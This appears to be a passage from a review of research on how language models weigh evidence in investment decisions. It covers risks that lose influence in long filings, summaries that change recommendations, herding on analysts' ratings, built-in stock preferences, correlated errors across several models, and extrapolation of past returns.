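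The length of the document seems to matter more than the distance between the risk and the decision. In an 8,000-token document, moving the paragraph about the risk from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the decision made almost no difference. Lengthening the document to 32,000 tokens, with the paragraph still 1,000 tokens before the decision, reduced the paragraph's influence by 0.8 points.

### Stronger models

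The largest open model, Qwen3.5-27B, responded at every length. Its response at 128,000 tokens was about as large as the main model's at 2,000, but two-thirds smaller than its own response in short filings. Alibaba's commercial model qwen3.8-max raised its estimated chance of default by 6.1 points in short filings and 3.2 points in the longest. This difference could be due to chance, since the response declined for only eight of the twelve companies when averaged across the two placements of the unrelated text. Liu and Liu say that stronger models delay the problem but do not avoid it. Their data support this for the 27B model, but not firmly for the commercial one.

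As the input to Google's inexpensive Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the risk's influence on its sell recommendations fell from 16.5 points to 4.2, while the influence on its default estimates barely changed, from 5.7 to 5.3. The number of companies for which the model found the risk also fell, from twelve to seven. A tester who used only one of these measures could misjudge the model.

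In the assistant version of the nine-billion-parameter model, the direction of the risk's effect depended on where the unrelated text was placed. With the text before the filing, the risk made the model less likely to recommend selling, by 3 to 5 points at 8,000 tokens and above. With the text after the filing, the risk made it slightly more likely to do so at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Liu and Liu have no explanation for this. This is the version people would use, and a recommendation that changes direction with the page order is arguably worse than one that ignores the risk.

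None of these systems was among the strongest of late 2026. In *VELD-QA* (2026), a test of questions about long documents, Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points of accuracy when they had to find the answer among retrieved pages that included all the right ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 20 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 26. But *General Decision Models* (2026) found that two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, still became less accurate as documents got longer. Both tests measured whether answers were right, not how much weight a model gave a fact in a decision, so their results do not show how the leading models would do on Liu and Liu's test.

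### Removing real passages

Because the researchers had written the risks themselves, they repeated the test with twenty real annual reports filed after the models' training cutoffs. Each report contained a passage about a specific risk or obligation, such as a settlement or dependence on one customer. The researchers compared the original report with a version that had neutral text in place of the passage. They also deleted other mentions of the passage's amounts from both versions.

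In excerpts of about 2,000 tokens, the real passages raised the 27B model's probability of "sell" by an average of 3.7 points (95% interval −0.3 to 7.9). The sixteen passages that were clearly bad news raised it by an average of 4.2 points, and the interval excluded zero. In the complete reports, the passages changed the probability by 0.0 points (interval −0.3 to 0.3), although the model retrieved the facts in all twenty cases. The main model did not respond to the real passages even in excerpts.

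These reports are more realistic but give weaker evidence of a fault. A complete report contains everything else the company disclosed, and a careful analyst might also conclude that one settlement hardly matters to a large, profitable business. An average of almost exactly zero across twenty companies is still suspicious, because at least some of the risks should have mattered.

### Two routes to the decision

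Liu and Liu next looked for where the model lost the fact. The main model's internal representation of the risk paragraph was about as clear in long documents as in short ones, so the model had read the paragraph. The problem must have arisen between reading it and making the decision.

This model carries earlier text forward in two ways. Attention lets it look back at stored information about any earlier token. The model also keeps a running summary, a fixed-size set of numbers that it updates as it reads. Because the summary's size is fixed, it has to leave out more of a longer text.

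To test the running summary, the researchers had the model read two versions of a short filing that differed in one paragraph, which contained the risk in one version and neutral text in the other. At the end of that paragraph, they swapped the summaries and let the model read the rest. When the model read the filing with the risk but had the neutral summary, the risk lost 65% of its influence, even though the model could still attend to the paragraph. When it read the neutral filing with the summary from the risky one, the risk had 44% of its usual influence, although the document never mentioned it. Swapping summaries between two neutral filings did not push the decision consistently in either direction.

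One test blocked the model's attention to the risk paragraph. This reduced the risk's influence on the decision by 44% to 48%, after subtracting the effect of blocking a neutral paragraph in the same way. The two routes interact, so the percentages aren't shares of the total effect, but they show that both routes carry the fact to the decision.

The researchers ran both experiments on filings of 2,000 tokens, where the risk still influenced the decision, so the experiments identify the routes but don't prove which one fails in a long document. A crowded running summary is a plausible cause, but Llama-3.1-8B has no such summary and its response to the risk disappeared too. In both models, the parts of attention most sensitive to the risk paragraph in the short filings gave it only a few percent as much extra weight in full-length ones. A direct question may still work because it names the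 risk the model should look for.

### What restored the response

Liu and Liu tried several changes to the procedure on the main model. The table again gives the influence on the probability of "sell", with the unrelated text placed first.

| Procedure | 2,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Read the filing and decide | +3.2 | +0.4 |
| Take notes on each section and decide from the notes | −0.1 | −0.1 |
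| Repeat the risk paragraph just before the decision | +0.2 | +1.3 |
| Answer a question about the risk, then decide | +12.6 | +8.5 |

The notes failed because most of them left out the risk. It was missing from all 24 sets of notes on short filings and from 21 of 24 on the longest. The notes had a length limit, and the model filled the space with figures from the start of each section, such as revenue and cash.

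In the successful procedure, the model first stated what the filing said about the risk, including the amounts and current status. The researchers put this answer just before the investment question and left the full filing in place. At 128,000 tokens, the risk then raised the probability of "sell" by 8.5 points, or by 5.5 if the unrelated text came after the filing. A restatement written by the researchers worked equally well. The procedure also worked when they inserted the invented risks into the twelve companies' complete annual reports, where their effect rose from −0.4 points to 4.3.

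It is less clear why an exact copy of the paragraph did so little. The restatement differed from it in wording, structure and focus, and the experiment did not test these separately. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) had more success with copying in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, but they also removed the long document. They had Mistral-7B copy the facts of a school math problem into a new, short prompt, which raised its accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% on the longest inputs they tried. Removing the surrounding text may therefore matter more than moving the evidence. Their problems had right answers, so the results also confirm that added length can make a model's answers worse, not just more cautious.

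Longer reasoning did not help qwen3.8-max. At 128,000 tokens, the risk raised its default estimate by 3.1 points without extended reasoning, 2.2 with a little and 0.2 with the most. In *RecaLLM* (2026), models copied facts from a prompt less accurately after solving a math problem than when asked for them directly, which suggests one possible reason. But more reasoning helps on some tasks with long inputs. In *CL-bench Life* (2026), which tests whether models can work from messy everyday documents, it raised GPT-5.4's success rate from about 15% to 22%. The failure in Liu and Liu's experiment may therefore be specific to one model or one kind of question.

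### Missing judgment or a repairable workflow

The main model fails the test on a full-length filing under the strong reading of native judgment, in which the bare model gets only the evidence. It cannot respond in proportion to a risk that leaves its recommendation unchanged. But it did respond to the same risk in a short filing, so it has some ability to weigh such evidence and loses it as the document grows. Liu and Liu see this mainly as a workflow problem, and the successful repair supports their view.

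The repair depended on a question that named the risk, however, so the researchers had already picked the one fact that mattered out of a long document. Choosing that fact is a large part of an analyst's job. An investment firm could use a standard list of questions about covenants, lawsuits, major customers and debts falling due, which would be cheap and probably useful. But much of the credit would belong to the people who wrote the list, and an unusual risk that they left out could still have no effect on the model's judgment.

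A better test of the model's own judgment would ask it to choose the five facts most important to the decision, restate them and then decide. If the model listed the inserted risk when it was severe but not when it was trivial, it would be doing the selection itself. The failed notes come closest to this in Liu and Liu's experiments, but they were general summaries with a tight length limit, which are a poor way to find out what a model considers important.

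### Whether a larger response is better

Marginal decision influence measures how far a decision moves, but there is no known correct amount. The only natural benchmark in the experiment is the short filing, where the main model's decision moved by 3.2 points. When the model first had to describe the risk, its decision moved by 8.5 points in the longest filing and 12.6 in the short one. Both are too much by that benchmark, and in the short filing there was no long text to obscure the risk. A model may well exaggerate a risk that it has just had to describe. The comparison filings could add to the gap, because there the model would answer the same question by reporting no such risk, which might make its decision more favorable.

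In short filings, longer reasoning cut qwen3.8-max's response from 6.1 points to about 2. Liu and Liu treat this as a loss of influence, but the reasoning may have corrected an overreaction. Only a few percent of companies with weak credit ratings default in an ordinary year, so a 6-point rise from one paragraph is large.

Questions with known answers avoid this difficulty. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, compares a model's scores with no evidence, with only the relevant evidence and with the full document:

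share of the benefit kept = (full document − no evidence) ÷ (relevant evidence only − no evidence)

If a model scores 30% with no evidence, 70% with the relevant passage alone and 50% with the full document, it keeps half of the gain from the passage. For investments, a tester could have the model forecast the probability of default for many real companies and compute Brier scores in the same three conditions. A restatement would count as an improvement only if it made the forecasts more accurate. An easier check would be to restate all seven degrees of severity and see whether the mild risks still produce a small response.

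### The same test on people

People also find facts without using them. In *Effects of comprehensive-income characteristics on nonprofessional investors' judgments*, Maines and McDaniel (2000) showed investors information about volatile gains, but it affected their judgments of a company only when it appeared in one particular financial statement. The format changed how much weight they gave the information but not whether they took it in. Professionals may have a similar problem. In *Fair Values, Comprehensive Income Reporting, and Bank Analysts’ Risk and Valuation Judgments*, analysts considered banks' risk management when judging risk, but they considered it when valuing the banks only if the accounts reported all changes in fair value.

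Irrelevant text can also weaken human judgment, a problem psychologists call the dilution effect. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors' Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) reviews experiments in which auditors judged the risk of fraud less extremely when irrelevant details were added to the relevant evidence. Experience may protect against this, since *The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence* found dilution among less senior auditors but not among managers and partners. A model could therefore look better in a test against only junior analysts than it would against senior ones.

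A matching test would give each analyst one version of each company's filing, either short or long, with either the risk or a neutral paragraph. No analyst should see two versions of the same filing, because a person, unlike a model in a new session, would remember the first. The analysts would estimate the chance of default before answering questions about the risk, because asking those questions first is the remedy that worked on the model. A second group could get the questions first, to test whether the remedy also works on people.

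The test would need about 1,400 independent estimates, 350 for each of the four versions, to have an 80% chance of detecting that the risk's influence is 3 percentage points smaller in long filings than in short ones. This assumes a two-sided test at the 5% level and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points among analysts' estimates for the same filing. If each analyst judged twelve companies, the test would need at least 117 analysts.

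The document's length is the harder problem. Reading 128,000 tokens at an ordinary speed takes more than six hours, and no analyst would carefully read that much legal text about unrelated companies. Analysts would skim or search the document, as they do at work, and the test should let them. A limit of 32,000 tokens, which take under two hours to read, would be more practical, and the main model's response to the fact had already disappeared at that length.

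## When a summary changes the recommendation

Investors can have a model summarize a long filing and then decide from the summary. A good summary should lead to the same decision as the full document. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on documents from the S&P 100, an index of very large American companies. Replacing the full document with a plain summary changed the decision for nearly a third of the management discussions and a quarter of the earnings calls, even though the summaries could be fluent and factually plausible.

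### One document, two decisions

The researchers used 300 management discussions, the sections of quarterly reports in which executives explain the results, and 297 question-and-answer sessions from earnings calls. The documents covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. They asked a model to summarize each document in exactly 20 bullet points, with one fact or figure per bullet, and to keep the most material facts. This plain prompt did not mention an investment decision.

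Two inexpensive models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then made the decisions. Each read either the full document or the summary and gave probabilities for three outcomes: a return below −5% over the next quarter ("bear"), a return above +5% ("bull"), or something in between ("neutral"). They had to ignore the share price and anything else they knew about the company, so their answers covered only what the document implied and were narrower than a recommendation to buy or sell.

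Lee and colleagues compared the answers in two ways:

- Flip rate = the share of documents for which the most probable outcome changes.
- Total variation distance = ½ × (|change in P(bear)| + |change in P(neutral)| + |change in P(bull)|). It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much probability moved from some outcomes to others.

In an invented example, a pump maker's sales rose 12%, mostly because customers ordered early to avoid a price increase. Management expects a weak next quarter but also reports a record backlog of orders. Summary 1 includes the sales growth but not the early orders, while Summary 2 includes the weak forecast but not the backlog.

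| Text | Bear | Neutral | Bull | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 20% | 42% | 38% | Neutral |
| Summary 1 | 14% | 40% | 46% | Bull |
| Summary 2 | 36% | 44% | 20% | Neutral |

Summary 1 flips the decision, and its distance is ½ × (0.06 + 0.02 + 0.08) = 0.08. Summary 2 doesn't flip the decision, but its distance is ½ × (0.16 + 0.02 + 0.18) = 0.18. Summary 2 would do more harm to an investor who sizes a position by the probabilities, even though it doesn't add to the flip rate.

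### How often the decision changed

A model can change its answer when it reads the same text twice, so the researchers also measured how often the answer flipped between readings of the full document. The flip rate averaged 7.0% for management discussions and 5.7% for earnings calls. After a plain summary, the rates were 31.5% and 24.9%, and the average distances were about 0.15 and 0.13.

*Flippin' heck* (Klement, 2026) reports how often rereading changed the decision for Gemini alone, about 11% and 9%, which implies that Claude Haiku's rates were only about 3% and 2%. Yet plain summaries flipped Claude's decisions nearly as often as Gemini's on management discussions (29.9% against 33.0%) and slightly more often on calls. A model that decides consistently when it rereads a document can therefore still change its decision when given a poor summary of it.

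Klement overstates the flips by describing them as changes from buy to sell or the reverse. The measure counts any change among the three outcomes, and many flips may be small moves between neutral and either buy or sell, as in Summary 1. On the other hand, the flip rate may understate the effect of the summary because the prompts named the company. A decision model that relied on information about the company from its training would tend to give the same answer for both texts.

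The result also depended on which model wrote the summary. Lee and colleagues compared plain summaries from four models and found that, on average, two models' summaries led to the same decision for 75% of the documents. Some of that disagreement is noise from rereading, but an investor who switches models should still expect a noticeable number of decisions to change.

### What the summaries left out

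To find out what was lost, the researchers had a model split the management discussions into single facts and label each one as headline or qualifying. A headline fact is a signal on its own, such as a rise in sales. A qualifying fact changes how to read a headline, for example by explaining its cause, comparing it with last year or warning that it won't last. Qualifying facts made up 25% of the content in the original discussions but only 9% in the summaries.

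Gemini's decision on Lockheed Martin, the defense company, was neutral after it read the full transcript of an earnings call, but bull after it read one summary of the call. Management had described Golden Dome, an American missile-defense program, as an opportunity that it could not yet quantify, and warned that older programs might cause further losses. The summary described munitions and Golden Dome as the main new source of growth and omitted the warning. A second summary kept both qualifications, and the decision stayed neutral.

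A summary can omit qualifying facts and change a decision without the omission causing the change. Lee and colleagues therefore ran an add-back test, restoring the omitted facts to see whether the original decision returned. The test needs a placebo that adds other material instead, because making the summary longer could by itself change the decision. The researchers conclude that the distortion has two recurring sources, missing context and the choice of summarizing model.

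A separate check also suggests that length is not the main problem. The researchers varied the summary limit from 5 to 40 bullets on 150 documents. Longer summaries brought the probabilities closer to those from the full document, but flips stayed well above the rereading noise.

The plain prompt probably caused part of the loss. It required a single fact in each bullet and did not allow facts to be combined, so a sales figure and its explanation almost had to go in separate bullets. With only 20 bullets, including an explanation then left less room for other headline facts. A junior analyst given the same instructions might well leave out the same things.

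### Remedies and the flips that remain

The simplest remedy was to improve the prompt by telling the summarizing model that another model would make an investment decision from the bullets alone, and that the summary should lead to the same decision as the source. The new prompt also called for comparisons alongside numbers, and for caveats where they changed the interpretation. The summary still had 20 bullets, with about 240 to 250 words in total.

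A more elaborate method, Agentic Context Compression, starts with two such summaries, one from GPT-5.4-mini and one from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An agent looks for points where they disagree and searches the original for the relevant passages, making at least four checks. It then picks the summary that overstates less or, if they overstate about equally, the one that covers more of the important passages. The researchers also tried two other methods. In one, a model merges two summaries without seeing the source. The other uses LLMLingua, an older program that shortens a text by deleting less informative words.

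The table shows flip rates averaged over the two decision models.

| What the decision model read | Management discussions | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full document again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Plain summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| Summary from the better prompt | 21.2% | 22.1% |
| Two models' summaries, merged | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| Better of two summaries, chosen by the agent | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Text shortened by LLMLingua | 49.8% | 59.8% |

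When Gemini made the recommendations, the better prompt reduced flips on management discussions by 11.7 percentage points (95% interval 5.3 to 17.7). On earnings calls, the reduction was only 1.7 points, which could be due to chance.

The evidence that the agent helps is weaker. On management discussions, with Gemini deciding, the agent's choices had a flip rate of 20.3%, the same as always using DeepSeek's summary. On earnings calls, the agent did 3.7 points better than picking one of the two summaries at random, though the interval nearly included zero. The method requires two summaries and an agent's searches for every document, which costs more than a single summary and about as much as merging two. The better prompt is probably better value for most users.

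Even the best method changed about one decision in five, roughly three times as many as rereading alone did. A firm could send the doubtful cases back to the full document, as a commercial forecasting product that uses the method does when a disagreement remains unresolved. *FOCUS* (2026), designed for AI agents in general, instead scores each passage by how much it would affect the agent's future actions. It reports higher success rates on agent tasks with less text, but those tasks were not investment decisions.

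### Whether the original decision was right

The flip rate treats the decision a small model made from the full document as correct, without checking it against an expert's judgment or the later share price. A model can find a fact in a long document and still not use it, so a summary that puts a neglected risk in a short list might improve the decision. The flip rate would count that improvement as an error, and it would give a perfect score to a summary that preserved a bad decision.

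Lee and colleagues did use share prices in a case study of the commercial product. They measured its information coefficient, the correlation between predicted and actual returns, over three quarters for S&P 100 companies. With summaries chosen by the agent, the coefficient was 8.3% higher than with the original documents and 23.8% higher than with plain summaries. Plain summaries therefore lowered it by about an eighth compared with the original documents.

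If the gain over the original documents is real, the originals did not produce the best decisions, which undermines their use as the standard. But the gain may not be real. With about 100 companies in each of three quarters, a rank correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.06. The study gives only relative changes, and coefficients for real stocks are commonly a few hundredths, so an 8.3% gain would be a few thousandths. Comparing methods on the same stocks removes some of the noise, but three quarters are still very little evidence. Kim and colleagues withdrew a similar claim about ChatGPT's summaries.

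The choice of models also limits the study. A reader of Klement's article objected that the models were lightweight, and neither decision model was among the strongest of 2026. Stronger models may write better summaries or recover better from bad ones.

### Choosing what to keep

The flipped recommendations show that checking every line of a summary against the source is not enough. Summary 1 could be accurate in every bullet and still give the reader the wrong impression of the pump maker. To decide that the early orders matter more than the size of the dividend, a summarizer needs some idea of what will affect next quarter's results. Choosing what to keep is therefore a judgment, even though the summarizer never gives an estimate.

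The better prompt asked the model to preserve the source's overall signal, which a model can't do until it has worked out what the signal is. But the prompt also listed the kinds of evidence to look for, including guidance, demand, margins and liquidity, so the improvement did not come from the model's own judgment alone.

This also complicates tests in which a person decides and a model only prepares the material. *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures* (2025) reports a field experiment in which companies whose investors received AI summaries of annual reports got 46% more questions on conference calls, and the questions followed the summaries' topics more closely. The model influenced what the investors asked about, even though they wrote the questions themselves.

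Some companies already draft their filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information, according to Bloomberg Law's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026).

### Summaries written by people

In a direct comparison, analysts would write 20-bullet summaries of the same documents, and the same decision models would receive them. Lee and colleagues did not do this, but other studies have compared human and automatic summaries in different ways.

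Human summaries can also change decisions, particularly when the writer has something to gain. Cardinaels, Hollander and White (2017), in *Automatic Summarization of Corporate Disclosures*, found that 78 of 96 large American companies put a summary at the top of their earnings release, and that these summaries used more positive and fewer negative words than the text below. In an experiment, people with some investing experience valued a disguised company from its earnings release. Those who saw management's summary gave higher valuations than those who saw an automatic summary or no summary, even though everyone could open the full release.

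The automatic summaries came from LexRank, an older program that copies the sentences most similar to the rest of the document. It uses no knowledge of business, yet valuations after its summary were on average no different from those without a summary, according to Texas McCombs' *To Remove Corporate Bias, Let Algorithms Summarize Earnings*. Individual valuations could still have changed in both directions, so this doesn't show that LexRank would have a low flip rate. In another experiment, people rated automatic summaries of management discussions below management's own.

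The clearest evidence about lost qualifications comes from medicine, where the human writers were experts and had less reason to flatter. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries written for a physicians' newsletter. The odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times higher in the models' summaries than in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles. In a related test on abstracts, telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad generalization, while Claude models stayed close to the originals. Medical articles state their limits more carefully than most companies do, so the gap may differ for filings.

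*Decision-Oriented Text Evaluation* (Huang, Wang and Chen, 2025) compared market reports by financial journalists with reports that GPT-4o wrote from news about the same companies. Three experienced investors and three models picked stocks to trade after reading each kind of report. The table gives the average share of correct predictions.

| Readers and report | Journalists' report | GPT-4o's report |
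|---|---|---|
| People, morning report | 36.9% | 45.7% |
| Models, morning report | 42.0% | 44.5% |
| People, closing report | 46.9% | 54.8% |
| Models, closing report | 61.9% | 57.8% |

The participants did better with GPT-4o's reports, but there were only three of them, they made just a few trades per report, and the test covered only 30 days. The journalists' versions were also transcripts of broadcasts, which suit listeners more than readers. *Beyond Turing Test* (Takayanagi, Takamura and colleagues, 2024) gave five financial professionals and eight students summaries of earnings calls by either journalists or GPT-4. Both groups predicted the direction of the share price correctly about 61% of the time, but the published results don't separate the two kinds of summary.

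## Whether models form a view or repeat one

Analysts' reports contain opinions as well as facts, and a model that reads them can adopt the opinion without weighing the facts. Hu and Zhao (2026), in *Fin-Bias*, tested 19 models for this with 8,868 analyst reports from Yahoo Finance, each on an individual company. Each report is about 4,000 tokens long and states the analyst's rating in its first sentence, for example "We are maintaining our HOLD rating on Oracle". The models read every report in its original form, without the first sentence, and with a false rating in that sentence, so that Oracle's "hold" became "sell" while the rest of the text stayed the same. They had to analyze the report and answer bullish, neutral or bearish.

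The herding score measures how often a model agrees with a rating:

herding score = reports where the model's answer matches the rating ÷ all reports

| Model | Matches true rating, rating removed | Matches true rating, rating shown | Matches false rating | Expected match if it ignored the false rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.4% | 94.6% | 33.5% | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 89.5% | 95.9% | 48.8% | 5% |
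| Claude 4 Sonnet | 79.5% | 90.6% | 35.9% | 10% |
| Gemma 7B | 87.6% | 97.6% | 11.5% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.8% | 96.4% | 60.4% | 11% |

The last column follows from the first. Without the rating, GPT-5 disagreed with the analyst on 12.6% of the reports. Hu and Zhao picked each false rating at random from the two wrong ones, so a model that ignored the false rating would match it in half of those cases, or about 6% of reports. GPT-5 matched it more than five times as often. On average, the 19 models matched the false rating on 38% of reports.

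The high agreement in the first column is weak evidence of judgment. Analysts rated 72.3% of the 8,868 companies bullish and only 26 companies bearish, so a model that always answered "bullish" would score 72.3%. The text also still contains the analyst's opinions after the rating is removed. In the Oracle report, for example, the analyst expresses relief about a deal with TikTok. Gemma 7B's resistance to false ratings may not show independent judgment either, because a model that always answered "bullish" would match the false ratings only 14% of the time.

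### Whether agreement helped

Hu and Zhao also compared the ratings with each stock's return over the next 60 trading days, adjusted for its exposure to the market. They labeled the top 30% of each year's returns bullish, the bottom 30% bearish and the rest neutral. The analysts' ratings were right 33.1% of the time. Randomly shuffling the same ratings among the reports would give about 32.8%, and always answering "neutral" would give 40%.

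When models saw the analysts' true rating, most scored between 32% and 34%, similar to the analysts they were agreeing with. Without it, GPT-5 scored 33.6%, and several small models fell to about 27%. No model's average reached 40% in any version of the test, including those of three small models that the researchers trained further to resist analysts' opinions.

The researchers' simplest remedy, deleting every sentence that contained a strongly subjective word, raised GPT-4's accuracy from 33.9% to 35.9%. They attribute such gains to more independent thinking, but a shift toward "neutral" answers could also produce them. Neutral outcomes were 10 percentage points more common than bullish ones, so a model with no skill would gain 2 percentage points of accuracy by changing a fifth of its answers from bullish to neutral.

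### How far a rating should move a reader

Agreeing with an analyst isn't always a fault. The analyst may have spoken to customers or followed the company for ten years, and a competent reader should give that some weight. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives the right amount:

odds after the rating = odds before × (how often the analyst gives this rating to stocks that go on to beat the market ÷ how often to stocks that don't)

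Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a reader of a company's accounts thinks its shares have a 40% chance of beating the market, which is odds of 0.67. The reader then sees one of three ratings from two invented analysts:

| Rating | Given to stocks that beat the market | Given to the others | Ratio | New chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy, from a selective analyst | 60% | 30% | 2.0 | 57% |
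| Buy, from an analyst who likes most stocks | 75% | 70% | 1.07 | 42% |
| Sell, from the same generous analyst | 2% | 6% | 0.33 | 18% |

The generous analyst's "buy" should barely change the model's estimate, but the rare "sell" should change it a lot. If the model raises its probability that a stock will win from 40% to 75% after the "buy", its odds rise from 0.67 to 3. That shift would be justified if the analyst's "buy" ratings were 4.5 times as common among winning stocks as among losing ones, but the true ratio is 1.07. The model is copying the analyst if its estimate moves much further than the analyst's record justifies, or moves equally far whatever that record is.

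A reader who has already studied the analyst's full report should change their view less in response to the rating, because it mostly summarizes evidence they have already counted. If the rating follows entirely from the text, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader's view shouldn't change at all. A rating that contradicts the text is harder to interpret. It could reflect something the analyst left out or be a mistake, and a careful reader would probably point out the conflict.

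By this standard, the models in *Fin-Bias* moved too far toward the analysts' ratings. Those ratings contained almost no information about the next 60 days' returns, so the right ratio was close to 1. But the models could not have inferred this, and analysts usually look about a year ahead. As in the tests of summaries, a changed answer may also reflect only a small shift in probability. A better test would ask for probabilities and show the analyst's past record next to the rating. The same "buy" should then shift the model's probability more when the record is good.

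### Models that herd less than professionals

In another kind of experiment, models followed the crowd less than people did. Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat a classic herding experiment first run on financial professionals. Each participant has private information and can see what others chose. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), the models acted on their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Information cascades, in which participants ignore their own information and follow earlier choices, made up 0% to 9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

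These results don't contradict *Fin-Bias*, because the tasks differ. The herding experiment gave each model its own information to weigh against other people's choices, whereas in *Fin-Bias* all the evidence came from the analyst whose rating the model saw. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, notes that nobody has tested which behavior dominates in live markets. Following others can be rational when many informed people have chosen the same way, so a model that still acts on its own information 97% of the time may be giving that information too much weight.

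Experiments in simulated markets had similar results. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), most models traded at prices close to an asset's fundamental value in a setting where people usually produce bubbles and crashes. But the models ended with more similar portfolios than people do, which suggests that their strategies varied less.

### Leanings that come with the model

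A model that ignores the crowd can still fail to weigh the evidence because it already favors one side. *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025) found that seven models consistently favored particular investments, such as Apple shares. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six models for such leanings by giving them equal numbers of invented arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large American stocks. Each argument included a prediction that the price would move by 5%. The models chose "buy" or "sell" ten times per stock, with the arguments in a new order each time.

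preference score = |buy answers − sell answers| ÷ 10

DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.84 for technology stocks and 0.63 for basic materials. GPT-4.1 scored between 0.34 and 0.48 in every sector, a mild leaning compared with the average of about 0.25 for a model choosing at random. The researchers conclude that most of the models favor large companies, but a high score shows only that a model answered consistently about a stock, and its usual answer could have been to sell.

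The researchers then strengthened the arguments against each model's leaning. When every argument opposed it, the models changed their answers almost every time. With two arguments in favor and three against, they changed much less often, even though the claimed effects added up to a net 5% move against their leaning. In a separate test, each side had the same number of arguments, but the opposing ones claimed moves of 15%. Most models still changed their answers less than 60% of the time.

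A reader with strong earlier evidence about a company could reasonably show some resistance. Any earlier evidence the model had was in its training, where an investor can't check it. The researchers also say their design doesn't suit reasoning models, which can just add up the percentages.

### One announcement, opposite trades

Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, found that two models had leanings strong enough to make them trade in opposite directions on the same news. They simulated markets of 15 trading agents and announced that a company would issue shares to raise money, increasing its share count by about 30%. In all 30 markets where every agent used Mistral 7B, the agents that traded around the announcement only bought. In all 30 where every agent used Qwen 2.5 7B, they only sold.

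Either response is defensible, since the new money makes the company safer but leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of it. The uniformity is suspicious, because the agents had different instructions, cash and holdings, and a mixed group of investors would normally disagree. When these two models were combined with Llama 3.1 8B, only 4 of 30 markets had trades on just one side. Some Mistral agents declined to trade and gave bearish reasons, so the model could describe the case against the shares, but its agents never sold for such reasons.

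Wording changed how often the models acted. In mixed markets, a plain announcement of layoffs led 14.0% of Mistral agents to trade. A version that explained the consequences and described other traders' reactions led 74.7% to trade, and all of those that traded bought. Across the three models, orders went from 54 more sells than buys to 55 more buys than sells. The longer text made some new claims, so part of this response may have been justified. In a later study of six other events, Li and Bandyopadhyay kept the facts identical and added one favorable and one unfavorable comment. Net buying fell in all six. All three models are small and old by late 2026 standards, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording.

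### Three models and one vote

An investor could try to cancel out such leanings by asking several models and following the majority. This works best when the models' errors are independent. If three independent forecasters are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is 64.9% for p = 60.1%.

Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, checked this on daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek from February to November 2026, covering 24 large stocks, mostly in technology. When all three made a call on the same stock, each was right about 60.1% of the time on average, and their majority was right 59.9% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.96. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent voters:

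3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03

The correlation is so high because the models nearly always gave the same answer. All three answered "buy" in 97.0% of these cases in calm markets and 95.6% after a market fall. Identical calls on the same stock have to be right or wrong together, whatever the reasoning behind them, so the correlation doesn't show that the models reasoned alike. Zhang also left out "hold" answers, so if Claude answered "buy" and DeepSeek answered "hold", their disagreement wasn't counted. This probably makes the models look more unanimous than they were. Across all buy and sell calls, 27.5% of DeepSeek's were "sell", compared with 8.5% of Gemini's and 1.8% of Claude's.

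The practical warning still holds, since a third "buy" adds little when all three models rate almost everything a "buy". People can be just as one-sided. Zhang made 833 calls by hand on the same stocks, and 830 were "buy", a higher share than for any of the models.

### Extrapolating past returns

Individual stocks' returns tend to reverse over a week or so, but investors tend to expect recent winners to keep winning. A model trained on investors' writing may have learned to do the same. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, a paper for the American Economic Association's 2026 meeting. They had GPT-4o rank the stocks in 1,283 past contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by their expected return over the next week. They gave the model only the stocks' returns for the previous twelve weeks, without names.

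The researchers described both sets of forecasts with one formula, in which 10 is the best rank:

expected rank = 5.5 + a × (weighted average of past returns)

Each week in the average has b times the weight of the week after it. The degree of extrapolation is a × (1 − b), which is high when forecasts follow past returns closely and rely mostly on the latest week. It was 38.03 for GPT-4o and 12.19 for people. For both, the part of the forecasts that came from extrapolation pointed in the wrong direction on average.

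The gap between GPT-4o and people is probably exaggerated. People could also use news, while GPT-4o had only returns. The human figure also comes from average rankings by about a dozen people per contest, and averaging pulls ranks toward the middle. The model's habit still looks real, since it was about as strong in simulated contests from after the training cutoff and persisted when the researchers relabeled the same numbers as changes in cash flow.

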